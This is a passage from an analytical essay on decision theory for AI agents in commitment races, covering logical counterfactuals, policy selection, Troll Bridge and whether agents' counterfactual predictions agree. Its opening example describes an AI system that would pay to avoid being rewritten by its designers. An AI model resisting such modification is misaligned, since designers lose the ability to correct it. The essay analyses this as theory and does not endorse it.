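In their example, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million, and will do so only if confident that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can rewrite itself to refuse. A system that reasons causally doesn't do this, because it regards the researcher's prediction, which comes from the old code, as independent of anything it does now. If the researcher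 has predicted that it will pay, the system would rather be free to pay. Under some assumptions, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

This matters for commitment races because an opponent may have studied A's code long before A considered the opponent. A designer who mispredicts the opponent's response can't rely on A to correct the mistake later. But to refuse the blackmail, the system only has to accept that the researcher's copy will reach the same decision as it does. It doesn't need to know what would follow if pi were different. The example is a good reason to study how predictions depend on policies, but a much weaker reason to develop a complete theory of logical counterfactuals.

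Soares and Fallenstein concede that a satisfactory theory may not exist. Designers could then ask the AI system to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted. But the designers would still have to trust the system with that decision, and Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that present decision theory is good enough for this.

### Ordinary conditional probabilities

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* does without any special account of counterfactuals. The agent's early estimate for each policy π is an ordinary conditional expectation:

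Eₘ(U | the agent selects π)

where U is its payoff and m is the day on which it chooses. Its occasional random selections ensure that no policy has a probability of zero. They also correct mistakes. An agent that wrongly believed it would lose by taking $10 might otherwise take $5 every time and never find out.

In Chicken, A learns very different things from experimenting with actions than from experimenting with policies. Suppose A swerves except on a random 1% of occasions, when it dares as an experiment. B can read this policy but can't tell when an experiment is coming. With ε = 0.5, B gets −0.1 on average by daring and about −0.5 by swerving, so it dares. Every experiment therefore ends in a crash, and A concludes that daring is worth −10. Yet if A had a fixed policy of daring, B would swerve. A would discover this if it drew a whole policy at random and let B read it. Conditional probabilities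 over early policy choices can therefore give the right answer where those over actions give the wrong one, but only if B can see which policy A has drawn.

Demski doesn't think there is a single correct answer for such estimates to approach. An agent sees a different pattern of dependence at each level of computing power. Some levels fit people's intuitions about counterfactuals better than others, but none is the correct one.

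*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) adds an argument that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can offer bets that the agent will accept and is certain to lose on. The main obstacle is Troll Bridge, in which the agent proves that crossing a safe bridge is bad. The proof depends on the step "if I can prove that crossing is bad, I won't cross". Demski would block this step by keeping the two kinds of expectation separate, so that even in the hypothetical case where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, it could still value crossing at 10 and cross. The proof then fails, the agent never concludes that crossing is bad, and its two expectations agree in practice.

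He thought that work along these lines had a high chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals, though he hadn't yet constructed a theory that did. He also said that none of the essay's proposals would deal with counterfactual mugging. At best, then, they would help an agent judge its own options and other agents' responses, but would not solve counterfactual muggings over mathematical facts.

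Learning by experiment is also dangerous in a commitment race, where a single crash may be a war. Demski rejects compulsory random trials for a similar reason, since an agent that tried everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would rather the agent experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. But an agent too afraid of a crash to experiment may never learn that others would have swerved.

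### Answers that differ between agents

Soto thinks there is a more basic problem than slow learning. An agent can eventually check its predictions about mathematical facts, but when it considers several actions, it takes at most one and never finds out whether it was right about the others. Two agents could come to agree on all the mathematics they can check and still disagree about what would have followed from choices that neither made.

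Suppose A is considering a promise to swerve for any driver who also promises to swerve. Based on how it reasons about programs, A predicts that B would exploit the promise, so A doesn't make it. B would have predicted that it would swerve too. Because A never makes the promise, neither prediction is tested, and both agents could keep losing without a reason to change their minds. According to Soto, some logical inductors can stay in such a state forever, even as their beliefs about real mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. Random trials can get them out of it, but may also disrupt a good arrangement.

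Talking might not help, because B has to judge what A would do if B accepted A's offer, which is another counterfactual. Soto suggests that the agents could combine all their mathematical knowledge in a single reasoner and accept its answers, though they would first have to agree to do so. He is mildly optimistic that powerful agents would share enough habits of thought. He put the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate for this reason at 20%, assuming they aimed only to coordinate and leaving commitment races aside.

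If Soto is right, deterrence depends more on the agents agreeing than on their having a correct theory. A's firmness protects it only if B predicts that A would stand firm, and A will choose to be firm only if it predicts that B would notice. Each prediction could be reasonable by the standards of the agent making it, and the two could still fail to match.

According to Soto, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann would drop talk of counterfactuals and have agents update on everything. This would avoid the need for a theory of logical counterfactuals, but it would also give up logical updatelessness, which is the proposed remedy.

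### Testing the answers

Where agents can read each other's programs, researchers can check claims about how one driver would respond to another. They could ask an AI system how B's choice would change if they altered A's policy, then alter the policy and run B again. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured something different, which was how well systems predict what B will actually do. If systems from separate developers gave the same, correct answers even for untried policies, Soto's worry would be weaker, and the remedy might need only conditional probabilities. If they agreed about what programs do but not about what the programs would have done, better prediction alone wouldn't make deterrence reliable.

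Demski's proposal needs a construction in which counterfactual and conditional expectations come to agree, the agent crosses the bridge, and the agent doesn't have to risk a disastrous experiment to learn how others respond. Those who think a fuller theory is necessary could look for a bargaining game in which every agent that relies on early conditional probabilities does badly even though a better policy is available. No experiment of this kind can establish what would follow if a digit of pi were different. Defenders of the remedy would do best to avoid that question by having agents choose their policies before they know the other side's commitment.
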